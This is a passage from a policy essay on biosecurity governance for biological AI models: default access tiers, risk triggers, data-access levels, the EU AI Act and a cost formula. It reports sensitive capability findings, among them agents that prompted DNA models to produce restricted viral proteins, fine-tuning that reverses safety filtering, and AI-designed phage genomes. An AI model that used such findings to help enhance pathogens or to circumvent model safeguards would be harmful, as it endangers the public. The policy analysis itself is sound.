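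The same objection applies to DNA screening, the control the permissive side prefers. If American suppliers screen orders and a foreign supplier doesn't, an attacker can order from the foreign one. Curtis and colleagues recognize this and suggest that getting every country to adopt screening may matter more than inventing better screening tools. A country that could negotiate worldwide DNA screening might also be able to negotiate rules for the riskiest models.

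### Which claims 2026 has overtaken

Peppin and colleagues' finding on chatbots is now their most outdated. They cited a RAND experiment with 45 participants and an OpenAI experiment with 100, and neither found that chatbots gave people a statistically significant advantage over the internet in planning an attack. Rosetta Commons reports newer experiments in which people with minimal biological training used language models to match or beat PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting virology protocols. In another study, novices with language models were not significantly better than internet users at physical tasks such as manipulating DNA. The older finding may therefore still hold for physical lab work, but it no longer holds for advice.

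Chatbots can operate biological models for people who couldn't do so alone. Curtis and colleagues thought this was a minor concern in 2024, when GPT-4 mostly repeated the Rosetta software's tutorials, with mistakes. Rosetta Commons says researchers have since used general-purpose AI agents to get specialised DNA models to produce viral proteins that the models' developers had tried to exclude.

The claim that biological models are too weak to matter has also become harder to defend. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how scientists used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs produced working viruses when built. This doesn't show that the method would work for viruses that infect people. Still, Peppin and colleagues called the biological models of 2024 "brittle", and that word now understates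 what such models can do.

Their statement that there was no known misuse of a biological model has held up better. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved a chatbot, not a biological model. They do show that some people are seeking AI help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that the users hid their countries while asking Claude for this help.

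Rivera's complaint about threat models is partly out of date. Carter and Butchello have published risk levels with examples, and the Global Risk Index gives reviewers a structured way to rate a tool's capabilities and potential for misuse. These help people identify models that look worrying, but they don't supply an agreed test that would clear a model. Turner (2026) stresses in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that current evaluations are far from an estimate of real-world risk.

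Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biological weapons expert at George Mason University, made a more cautious claim that has mostly held up. At a 2024 event reported in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, Ouagrham-Gormley said that making biological weapons is very complicated and that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before regulating biological models. That understanding is still poor, but this position sets no deadline for acquiring it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build layers of defence before the capability becomes undeniable, because by then someone may have used it.

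### Danger that comes to light after release

Rivera concedes that nobody can control a model once it is open. Defenders of a permissive start can still dispute how much risk a particular release adds. Curtis and colleagues want evaluators to measure marginal risk, meaning what someone could do with the new model that they couldn't do about as easily with existing tools. If ten similar models are already public, withholding the eleventh protects very little. This is a good argument for the typical protein model, but not for the most important releases, which are the first models to do something new.

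Another answer is to make the model safer before publishing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that removing hazardous data before training was an effective and selective safeguard for protein models, though not necessarily a durable one once users fine-tune them. Chan and colleagues describe an experimental technique that alters a DNA model's weights so that standard fine-tuning is less effective at recovering restricted abilities. Both approaches make misuse harder and would suit a developer who wants to publish openly.

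A third option is to control the few dangerous datasets and leave the models alone, since pathogen data are expensive to produce. More than 100 researchers have endorsed such a framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Rivera supports tiered access to the most sensitive data but warns that vaccine developers need much of the same data. Data that have already been published can't be recalled.

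### Who would look for the danger

A permissive start gives developers no reason to examine their models, so the penalty default argument against it still stands. The law mostly doesn't give them a reason either. Qureshi and colleagues show why the EU's AI Act misses ESM3. The Act's safety duties cover only general-purpose models, which the European Commission's guidelines identify by whether they took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language. Qureshi and colleagues report that even the smallest ESM3 model took about ten times that much computing, but it generates proteins, so its provider appears to have no safety duties under the Act.

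The best permissive answer is for governments to assess the models. Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins and her co-authors, who favour more regulation, have called on governments to evaluate models trained on very large or especially sensitive biological datasets before release. Rivera proposes that federal agencies keep an up-to-date list of worrying capabilities, and that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models that academics can't host themselves. Curtis and colleagues suggest that agencies offer evaluation toolkits and expert advice, and that funders favour applicants who use them. Developers would remain free to publish, and public money would pay for most of the evaluation.

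This would need new agency policies or legislation, which Congress has yet to pass. Rivera's plan also makes one exception to the permissive start. Federally funded projects whose developers expect to produce a model with a worrying capability would need a review before release, so those models would start under restriction.

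## Setting a provisional tier from a model's visible features

A fuller version of the exception in Rivera's plan would replace the single default with a starting tier based on a few visible features of each model, called triggers. Triggers are facts the developer knows before release, such as how much computing the training took or whether the training data included human viruses. A model with no triggers starts open, while a model with one or more starts in a higher provisional tier and stays there until someone assesses it.

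Triggers miss some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones. As a made-up example, suppose 10 of 1,000 unassessed models are dangerous, and the triggers flag 100 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Two dangerous models would then start open, and 92 harmless ones would start restricted. Starting every model open would leave all 10 dangerous models open, while starting every model restricted would restrict all 990 harmless ones. Triggers are a worthwhile compromise only if they identify dangerous models much better than chance, since flagging 100 models at random would catch about one dangerous model.

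### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because it is a single number that developers can estimate before training starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Belfer Center, Harvard, 2026) notes that the reports had to cover training, testing and data ownership. The reports did not affect who could download a model, so the threshold gave the government information without setting a tier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

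A common estimate of training compute for models like Evo 2 is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the units of data the model reads). The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so its training took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 22 times the threshold in Biden's order. The smallest models in Epoch AI's catalogue used about a thousandth of the threshold, roughly the 10²⁰ operations that a good graphics processor can perform in a day.

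A compute trigger therefore flags a few large, general models and misses small ones, even when their subject is worrying. For example, it misses GEMME, the laptop-trained predictor of mutations in viral proteins. It can also miss fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on human viruses adds very little compute but may produce a more worrying model than Evo 2 itself. Regulators could count the original model's compute too, but that would flag every harmless fine-tune of a large model.

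Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, an article published in *Science* in August 2024, combined compute with a second criterion. They asked governments to require evaluation before release for two narrow groups of models:

- models trained with very large compute, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data;
- models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

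They wanted to leave other models alone because trying to control a large part of AI research "would likely do more harm than good". A flagged model would be held back at first. After an evaluation, officials would decide on restrictions "with a presumption toward openness", so they would need a reason to keep the model restricted.

A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss even Evo 2, which used about 1/45 of that amount. The threshold was only an example, but if regulators adopted it, tier placement would depend almost entirely on the data criterion.

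### Viruses in the training data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* collects some direct evidence that viral training data matters. The developers of ESM3 trained one version without viral proteins, and it did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. When some of the paper's authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses, it got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen and at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants would escape immunity.

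These results also show how much a data trigger can miss. A developer can truthfully report that a model was not trained on human virus data and release the weights, and someone else can then fine-tune the model on that data. This happened to the original Evo within weeks of its release, although Bloomfield and colleagues note that the added data came from a benign virus family. According to AISI, undoing data filtering often takes much more computing than undoing safeguards added after training, and developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Filtering is a reason for a lower starting tier, but that tier should apply only to the model as released. Anyone who fine-tunes the model on viral data would have to apply the trigger again to the new version.

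A data trigger can also flag too many models. Large public protein databases contain many viral proteins, so the trigger would flag a model trained on a whole database even if its developers never thought about viruses. Jaime Yassif of NTI considers it a key open question whether data controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader set. She is confident only that the answer can't be all or nothing.

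### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which control access to data before anyone trains a model on it. The levels apply only to newly created data. A version of the paper also appeared in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
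|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect people | Someone approves each use |
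| BDL-4 | How variants become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would be at BDL-0. Existing public collections of viral genomes would stay open, so a model trained only on those would face no new controls.

The levels classify data, but they would also set a starting tier for some models. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they bring their code to the data and can take out only checked results. The paper proposes that these systems bar the export of raw weights from models trained on highly hazardous data. Such a model would start closed, before anyone had assessed it. The authors think most other models would be more open as a result, because a published model is less worrying if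 the data needed to make it dangerous is hard to get.

The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from a new, independent Pathogen Data Board. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the researcher could appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government grantees. Regulators would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

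The BDL proposal calls for clear rules because scientists have struggled with older policies that depended on whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet its definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. The proposal acknowledges that the board would need to specify virus families, data types and quantities before researchers could apply the levels consistently.

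The scheme also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model mostly learns abilities close to its training data and that laboratory data on what viral variants do is especially important. The authors note that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say the levels will need revising if large models can learn enough from sequences. The Belfer Center agrees that nobody has fully worked out which data creates which risk, but sees this as a reason to take precautions now rather than wait.

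### New laboratory measurements

Laboratory measurements are a more specific trigger than viral data in general. Carter and Butchello explain that a lack of data limits what biological AI models can do, particularly for pathogens, so a model trained or validated on new measurements may have abilities no other model has. This partly answers the permissive side's argument about marginal risk, because others can't easily copy a model that uses a laboratory's own unpublished measurements.

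Most new experimental data has nothing to do with pathogens, though. It could come from a company testing 10,000 enzymes for laundry detergent, for example. The trigger therefore needs to be narrower. Carter and Butchello suggest a high level mainly when the data is related to pathogens and the developers generated it at large scale or over several rounds of testing and retraining.

Because this trigger counts validation, a developer who shows in the laboratory that a model's designs work may have to move it up a tier, while one who never tests them can leave it lower. Wagner described a similar problem in US environmental law, where companies that investigate their own risks face more regulation. The problem is probably less serious here, because biologists need laboratory results to publish in good journals and persuade others to use their models. And validation does make a model more useful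 to an attacker, who would otherwise have to find out which designs work.

### Generality and stated purpose

A model that handles many kinds of organism can be adapted to uses its developers never considered, so generality is a reasonable trigger for large foundation models. But this trigger misses specialised tools, such as a model that predicts immune escape in a single virus family, which could be among the most worrying models.

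Assessing each model separately also misses what models can do in combination. Hopkins (2025) points out in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that one narrow model's output can be another's input. For example, one model might generate a viral genome and another predict its virulence, but neither would look general if a regulator examined it on its own.

Stated purpose is the easiest trigger to check, and it flags specialised tools that compute and generality miss, such as a model advertised as predicting which mutations make a virus spread. But many legitimate purposes are close to harmful ones. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight types of tool. They include vaccine design because a model that helps researchers understand immunity could also help someone evade it. If regulators flagged every vaccine tool, they would burden the people they most want to help.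 Purpose is also the easiest trigger to disguise, so if regulators exempted vaccine tools, developers could obtain the exemption by rewriting a paragraph.

### Guidance for developers without a full assessment

Carter and Butchello combine several of these triggers. They think a proper assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes work, where those programmes get stuck and what different attackers want. Many developers have no access to such people, so Carter and Butchello's guidance helps them estimate a level themselves "in the absence of a full risk assessment".

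A developer first considers how far the model could enable any of the listed misuse scenarios. She then checks for three additional risk factors: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything known, and generality. There is no scoring formula, so she has to weigh the answers herself. The four examples given earlier with the access rules show how she might do this.

| Example | Level | What seems to decide it |
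|---|---|---|
| Model that scores whether a protein interacts with other molecules | 1 | It scores interactions and does not design anything |
| Broad protein or genome model, not validated in the laboratory | 2 | It is very general, but nobody has shown that its outputs work |
| Model that redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | 3 | It has a worrying ability but is unlikely to work on other viruses |
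| Model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new data on variants | 4 | It combines dangerous subject matter with new measurements |

Nobody has shown that the broad model is dangerous, so a permissive start would put it at level 1. Carter and Butchello put it at level 2 because of its generality. The guidance therefore gives general models a mildly restrictive start, while a simple interaction scorer, also unassessed, starts fully open.

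Many of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought the level 2 checks would reduce risk without much burden on users. Keeping a registration page running could still be difficult for a group with little money or high staff turnover, and a broken page would block users who were meant to have access.

The guidance depends on developers judging their own models, and two developers could reasonably reach different levels. RAND is developing a "RIO calculator" that might make these judgements more consistent. Developers would enter their model's characteristics and release plans, and receive a calibrated estimate of risk and suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate, so a low score would be a reason for a low starting tier but would not show that the model is safe. RAND also plans a partly automated system that would read technical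 descriptions of new tools and pick out those that experts should review. This could catch some models that their developers had rated too low.

The Belfer Center wants Congress to require binding national standards that draw on both the NTI framework and the data levels. It also recommends that developers of frontier biological design tools document a risk assessment before releasing weights. Its report proposes regulating models that fall below the compute thresholds for general-purpose AI but either exceed biology-specific capabilities or have "been trained on biological data". Taken literally, the last condition covers every biological AI model, so it would need a narrower definition to work as a trigger.

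### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act already has a trigger with legal force. It is a rebuttable presumption, meaning the law treats a conclusion as true until someone provides good enough evidence against it. The Act, as published in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must meet stricter duties, including safety evaluations and measures to reduce risk.

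Below 10²⁵ operations, the burden of proof is on the Commission. It can still designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but it must base the decision on criteria in the Act. One criterion is the type of inputs and outputs, and the Act lists biological sequences as an example. The Act's default is therefore restrictive above the threshold and permissive below it.

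The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, which excludes most biological models. The vast majority are too small to meet the 10²³-operation test for that label in the Commission's guidelines, and the large ones generally fail the language test. Models developed solely for scientific research are also exempt. This exemption lowers the starting tier based on a model's purpose, and it probably covers much academic work.

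Hopkins suggests two ways for the Commission to bring the largest biological models under the Act without amending it. It could clarify that "language" includes the language of proteins or DNA, since the guidelines don't specify human language. Or it could use a provision that covers models with "significant generality" that competently perform a wide range of tasks. Hopkins argues that ESM3-large qualifies because it works across the sequence, structure and function of proteins. She prefers general guidance to decisions on individual models, which could be inconsistent and would miss models that nobody brought to the Commission's attention.

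Even if the Commission agreed, the presumption would not apply to ESM3-large. Hopkins gives its training compute as 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk, and Evo 2 is in the same range by the estimate above. ESM3-large's provider would have to give regulators documentation and information, but would face the stricter duties only if the Commission designated the model. The threshold was chosen with chatbots in mind and is probably too high for biological models.

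Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models under the Act, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the first enforcement test involves OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawmakers amended the Act this year, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

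Enforcers have given the gap for biological models less attention. Qureshi and colleagues were still arguing in 2026 that ESM3 should count as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has at least studied the field. Its *Biological AI models* (2026) describes research on 480 models that identified policy considerations for the EU.

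For providers the Act does cover, the presumption determines who must assess a model, but GovAI finds that these providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Three models under three rules

Consider three invented models, none of which anyone has assessed:

- **Interaction scorer.** A university group trains a small model on public protein structures. It scores how likely two proteins are to stick together.
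- **Genome model.** A consortium trains a model on public genomes from bacteria, plants and animals, using 3 × 10²³ operations. It predicts which stretches of DNA are likely to matter to the organism. Nobody has tested its predictions in a laboratory.
- **Virus predictor.** A vaccine group measures how thousands of mutations in a common-cold virus affect antibodies, and trains a small model to predict the effect of others.

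Suppose that the restrictive start is level 3, the permissive start is level 1, and the trigger rule follows Carter and Butchello's guidance.

| Model | Restrictive start | Permissive start | Trigger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction scorer | Level 3. The group must vet users, or get an assessment to move the model down | Level 1. The group publishes the weights | Level 1. The group records the model's features and publishes the weights |
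| Genome model | Level 3. The consortium must vet users, or get an assessment | Level 1. The consortium publishes the weights | Level 2. The consortium sets up registration and a licence, and may seek an assessment to reach level 1 |
| Virus predictor | Level 3. The vaccine group must vet users, or get an assessment | Level 1. The group publishes the weights, and anyone who is worried must find evidence of danger | Level 3. The group must vet users, or get an assessment |

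The restrictive start gives three developers a reason to seek an assessment, while the permissive start gives them none. One of the three is the developer of the interaction scorer, and an assessor would probably learn very little from assessing that model. The trigger rule focuses mainly on the virus predictor and places a smaller demand on the genome model.

The virus predictor's level is debatable. Like the level 4 example, it uses new measurements of what viral variants do, but a cold virus is hardly a high-risk pathogen. A cautious developer might choose level 4 and ask users for grant documents. Under the Biosecurity Data Levels, the group would have had to classify its measurements before making them. The measurements would probably be BDL-3, because they concern immune evasion in a virus that infects people. The group might then have to train the model in a secure environment.

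A rule based only on compute would rank these two models in the wrong order. The 10²³ threshold in Biden's order would cover the genome model but not the virus predictor, and the EU's presumption would apply to neither.

If another group fine-tunes the genome model on sequences from human viruses, the permissive start lets the group publish the result without notifying anyone. Under the trigger rule, the new model starts at a higher tier because of the viral data. If the group ignores the rule, the consortium still has a record of who registered to download the original. That record offers modest protection, provided nobody has passed the weights on.

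### Gaming and going stale

Developers who know the triggers can try to avoid them. They could stop training just below a compute threshold, describe an immune-escape predictor as a vaccine tool, or postpone laboratory validation until after publishing the weights. They could also train on synthetic data, which is generated by another AI model, instead of restricted measurements. The Belfer Center reports that AI firms are increasingly using synthetic data because good biological data is scarce, and it wants federal data rules to cover synthetic data too.

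Using several triggers makes them harder to evade, because a developer who stays below a compute threshold still has to report viral data. But each added trigger also flags more harmless models. If five triggers each independently flag 5% of harmless models, together they flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real triggers would overlap, so the total would be lower, but a long list could gradually become a restrictive default.

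Academic developers would also find it hard to misreport a model's features, because they normally publish their training data, methods and laboratory results, and a funder or journal can compare the declaration with the paper. Companies that publish little are harder to check, so the rule would need audits and penalties for them, such as the civil fines that the Belfer Center recommends for failing to comply with federal AI safety requirements. A developer who intends harm would ignore any of these schemes, including one that starts unassessed models in a restrictive tier.

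Triggers can also go out of date without anyone cheating. When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2024, models could produce only "blurry" images of bacterial genomes. Scientists have since used AI to design complete viral genomes that work in bacteria. Better training methods could let small models do what only large ones can do today, and laboratory measurements will matter less if models learn enough from sequences.

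The usual reply is to revise the triggers regularly. The Pathogen Data Board would do this for data, and Carter and Butchello want experts to keep updating their guidance. Bloomfield and colleagues would give regulators "sufficient, although not unlimited, flexibility" to change which models need evaluation. Regular revision is sensible, but the record so far is poor. The US reporting threshold lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it, and Hopkins identified the gap in the EU guidelines within months of their publication.

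Revision also can't fix every mistake, because nobody can recall dangerous models published while a trigger was too narrow. This is a reason to set triggers somewhat too broadly when they lead only to mild restrictions. Requiring an email check for every general model would be a tolerable mistake, but requiring grant documents would not, so the strictest levels need narrower triggers, such as new measurements of dangerous viruses.

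## How likely an unassessed model is to be dangerous, and which mistake costs more

The choice between these starting rules depends partly on how many unassessed models are dangerous, which nobody knows because nobody has examined them. The closest thing to an estimate comes from the Global Risk Index, whose reviewers marked 13 of 57 leading tools (23%) Red. If the same share held for all 1,131 tools the reviewers found, about 260 would be Red. But the 57 tools aren't typical of the field, and a Red rating doesn't quite mean that a tool is dangerous.

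### How the reviewers chose and scored the tools

Toby Webster and colleagues at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, published the index in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), another member of the team, explained the method in a webinar, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering and predicting the properties of pathogens. A literature search found 890 tools in these categories, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131 from 76 countries. The team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then cut these to a "minimal set" of 57. They gave each of the 57 a single score that combined ratings of its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

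Zakaria's results put 23% of the 57 tools in the top band, 26% in the middle and 51% at the bottom. These percentages match the counts in RAND's summary, which has 13 Red tools, 15 Amber ones and 29 in neither group. The total number of tools is less certain. Chan and colleagues give it as 1,107, but a difference of 24 tools is too small to matter for the calculations below.

The index also covers a fast-growing field at only one point in time. Chan and colleagues note that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research, and the index includes no models released in 2026.

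### What "Red" means

Zakaria labels the top band, Red, "Recommended action" and the middle band "Consider action". The rest need no immediate action. A Red rating means that the reviewers thought someone should act on the tool, not that anyone had misused it or that a laboratory had shown that misuse would work. Zakaria also recommends urgently assessing the priority tools in greater depth, using evaluations and red-teaming (having testers try to misuse the tool), which suggests that the ratings did not settle how dangerous those tools are.

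The rating also combines what a tool can do with how easily people can get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the 23% to dangerous capabilities and accessibility together. A tool might therefore be Red partly because anyone can download it, and might score lower if users had to register. Chan and colleagues report no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was, so developers do not seem to have been more careful with the more worrying tools. Eight of the 13 Red tools were already fully open source.

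Outsiders can't check the ratings because the index doesn't name its 57 finalists. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) found this when they tried to work out which US and UK rules cover the riskiest tools for their *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. They interpret the omission as a deliberate choice to avoid giving attackers a list of tools to seek out. That is a good reason, but it means the 13 rests on one team's judgement, and nobody else can tell whether it is too high or too low.

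Manlangit and colleagues also report that protein engineering had more tools needing immediate action than any other category. This slightly weakens the case for the triggers in the last section, since a tool can design proteins without being trained on much viral data. However, the finding may only reflect how many protein tools reached the final 57.

### Three estimates of the share that are dangerous

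The team picked the 57 for advanced capability, and for variety, including variety in their misuse-relevant capabilities. Using them to estimate the danger of all biological models is like estimating how many drivers speed by stopping only sports cars. There are at least three ways to use the figure:

- **23%.** This is 13 out of 57. It's reasonable for a rule that covers only models about as advanced as the finalists.
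- **7.4%.** Suppose that 23% of the 367 shortlisted tools would have been marked Red, and that all the tools that missed the shortlist are harmless. Then about 84 of the 1,131 are dangerous.
- **1.1%.** Suppose that the reviewers caught every dangerous tool among their 57 finalists. Then only 13 of the 1,131 are dangerous.

The middle estimate is probably too high, because the finalists were the most interesting of the shortlisted tools. The lowest estimate is too low if even one of the 310 shortlisted tools that didn't become finalists is dangerous. All three estimates count Red tools as dangerous and Amber tools as harmless. If closer study cleared ten of the 13 Red tools and found no other dangerous ones, the dangerous share of the catalogue would fall to about 0.3%. If the Amber tools turned out to be dangerous as well as the Red ones, nearly half of the finalists would be dangerous.

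The catalogue is also incomplete, and the tools it misses are probably more obscure and less dangerous on average. Each harmless tool it misses makes the estimated share of dangerous tools slightly too high. Such lists can also miss well-known tools. Manlangit and colleagues found that the Epoch AI data they used left out ProteinMPNN, one of the most popular protein design tools.

### The break-even point

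A permissive start leaves some dangerous models open, and a restrictive start restricts some harmless ones. Comparing the two mistakes takes five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an unassessed model is dangerous.
- *l* is the yearly loss from leaving a dangerous model open. It is an average over many years in which nothing happens and perhaps one in which something terrible does.
- *c* is the yearly cost of restricting a harmless model, such as researchers' wasted time and the projects they give up.
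- *t* is how many years a model waits for its assessment.
- *T* is how many years an openly released model stays useful enough to matter.

If unassessed models start in a permissive tier, harmless models cause no loss. A dangerous model causes a loss of *l* a year for all *T* years, because its weights can't be recalled even if a later assessment finds the danger. The average loss per model is *p* × *l* × *T*, where *p* is the share of models that are dangerous.

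Under a restrictive start, dangerous models cost nothing, and a harmless model costs *c* a year until an assessment clears it. The average cost per model is (1 − *p*) × *c* × *t*. The restrictive start is therefore better when

*l*/*c* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*t*/*T*)

The left side is how many times worse it is to leave a dangerous model open for a year than to restrict a harmless one for a year. The right side is the threshold this ratio must exceed, which the table gives for each of the three estimates of *p*.

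| Models the rule covers | Share dangerous | Bar if no assessment comes in time (*t* = *T*) | Bar if assessment takes 6 months and models last 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models like the 57 finalists | 13 of 57 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| All 1,131 tools, higher estimate | 84 of 1,131 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| All 1,131 tools, lower estimate | 13 of 1,131 | 86 | 8.6 |

Of the 57 finalists, 44 are harmless and 13 are dangerous, or about 3.4 harmless models for each dangerous one. If no assessment ever arrives, restricting all 57 would mean about 3.4 needless restrictions for each dangerous release prevented. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than 3.4 times as much damage as a needless restriction. Across the whole catalogue, there might be 86 needless restrictions for each dangerous release prevented, so a dangerous release would have to do more than 86 times as much damage.

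Two people who agree about *l* and *c* can therefore reasonably disagree about the default if one is thinking of frontier models and the other of every model a university produces. For example, if *l*/*c* is 20 and assessments never arrive, a restrictive default is right for the finalists but wrong for the whole catalogue on the lower estimate. If assessments arrive after six months, it is right for both.

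### What the formula assumes

Neither *l* nor *c* is known, so the table shows only how large their ratio would need to be. Several simplifications also affect the bars:

- **Restriction works perfectly.** If it prevents only half of the loss from dangerous models, every bar doubles. Leaks, stolen weights and users who pass the checks dishonestly would all have this effect.
- **Restricting a dangerous model costs nothing.** In fact, vaccine developers may need it. If restricting a dangerous model costs *c* a year too, every bar goes up by 1. That barely matters for the 86, but it raises the 0.34 to 1.34. The correction makes sense, since it can't be worth restricting a model that does less damage than the restriction.
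- **Assessments are always right.** If assessors cleared some dangerous models, a restrictive start would prevent less loss. If they failed to clear some harmless ones, it would cost more.
- **Models are simply dangerous or harmless.** Real models vary, and a few might account for most of the expected loss.
- **Developers behave the same way under both rules.** A restrictive start might lead developers to seek assessments, which would lower *t*. It might also lead some to abandon useful models, which would raise *c*.
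- **The cost of the assessments doesn't count.** A restrictive start would need many more of them, including for models that are obviously harmless.

Most of these simplifications make a restrictive default tier look better than it is. The main exception is that the formula leaves out the benefit of encouraging assessments.

### How much irreversibility matters

The formula can also be used to quantify the effect of irreversibility. If a developer could delete every copy of a model's weights as soon as an assessment found it dangerous, the model would be open only during the wait, and the expected loss from a permissive start would be *p* × *l* × *t*. The expected loss under each rule would then be proportional to *t*, so the bar would be (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 3.4, 12.5 and 86, however long the assessment took.

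Since nobody can delete the copies, the real bar is this number multiplied by *t*/*T*. If the model has a five-year useful life, irreversibility makes the bar ten times lower with a six-month wait, but only two and a half times lower with a two-year wait. If no assessment arrives within the model's useful life, irreversibility makes no difference, because a developer who never learns that a model is dangerous wouldn't recall it even if they could.

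The strength of the irreversibility argument therefore depends on assessment capacity. Suppose assessors reach 3% of models in six months, roughly the share with any assessment or evaluation in Epoch AI's catalogue, and never reach the others. The average wait over five years is then about 4.9 years, and the bar for the whole catalogue on the lower estimate falls only from 86 to 84. If assessors reached half the models in the same time, it would fall to 47.

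The value of *T* is also open to dispute. The calculation assumes that restricting a dangerous model prevents harm for the model's whole useful life. If another group publishes an equivalent after two years, the restriction prevents only two years of harm, so a five-year *T* is too long. The permissive side's argument about foreign laboratories therefore supports a shorter *T*. With a *T* of two years and a six-month wait, irreversibility lowers the bar fourfold instead of tenfold.

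### What the models can do so far

The size of *l* depends on what a dangerous model would let someone do. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reviewed this for the Department of Defense in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) and found a large difference between simple and complex designs.

AI tools could already design single molecules, including toxins that might get past DNA suppliers' screening. Using AI to make an existing pathogen more harmful was much harder. Some models could predict specific traits, such as whether a viral variant would escape an antibody. But how easily a virus spreads and how ill it makes people depend on many interactions between the virus and its host, and there was too little good data for a model to learn them.

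The committee concluded that AI tools could not perform the most complex task, designing a new virus that could start an epidemic, according to *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a summary of the relevant chapter. The data needed for this are missing and would be extremely difficult to produce, even for legitimate research. The committee also stressed that laboratory work remains a major obstacle.

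The summary also relays a broader claim that no available tool could design a working virus from scratch, which now needs qualifying. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the DNA models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team generated thousands of candidate sequences, selected nearly 300 and managed to build 285. Of these, 16 produced viruses that reproduced and killed *E. coli*. Some of the 16 outcompeted a natural virus called phiX174. A mixture of them also killed bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174, which could make them useful as treatments.

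The 16 new AI-generated viruses that *Science* reported in August 2026 are almost certainly the same 16 that BlueDot Impact (2025) included in its account of the field as of September 2025. Counting the two reports as separate breakthroughs would overstate how fast the field is moving.

The experiment shows that a model can write a whole working genome, which is more than designing one protein but still a long way from designing a human pathogen. The team based its designs on phiX174, a small and well-studied phage, and only about one design in 18 worked. Researchers can find the working designs by testing hundreds of them on bacteria, but they have no comparably quick and safe way to find out whether a virus would spread between people. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that Evo 2's working phage genomes stay close to known sequences, though they don't think this removes the safety concern.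 They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI-enabled biological attacks, gave a similar assessment in August, saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", as Owens reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra was more worried about open tools from universities and research institutes than about those of drug companies, which mostly keep their tools and data to themselves.

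### Who can use a dangerous model

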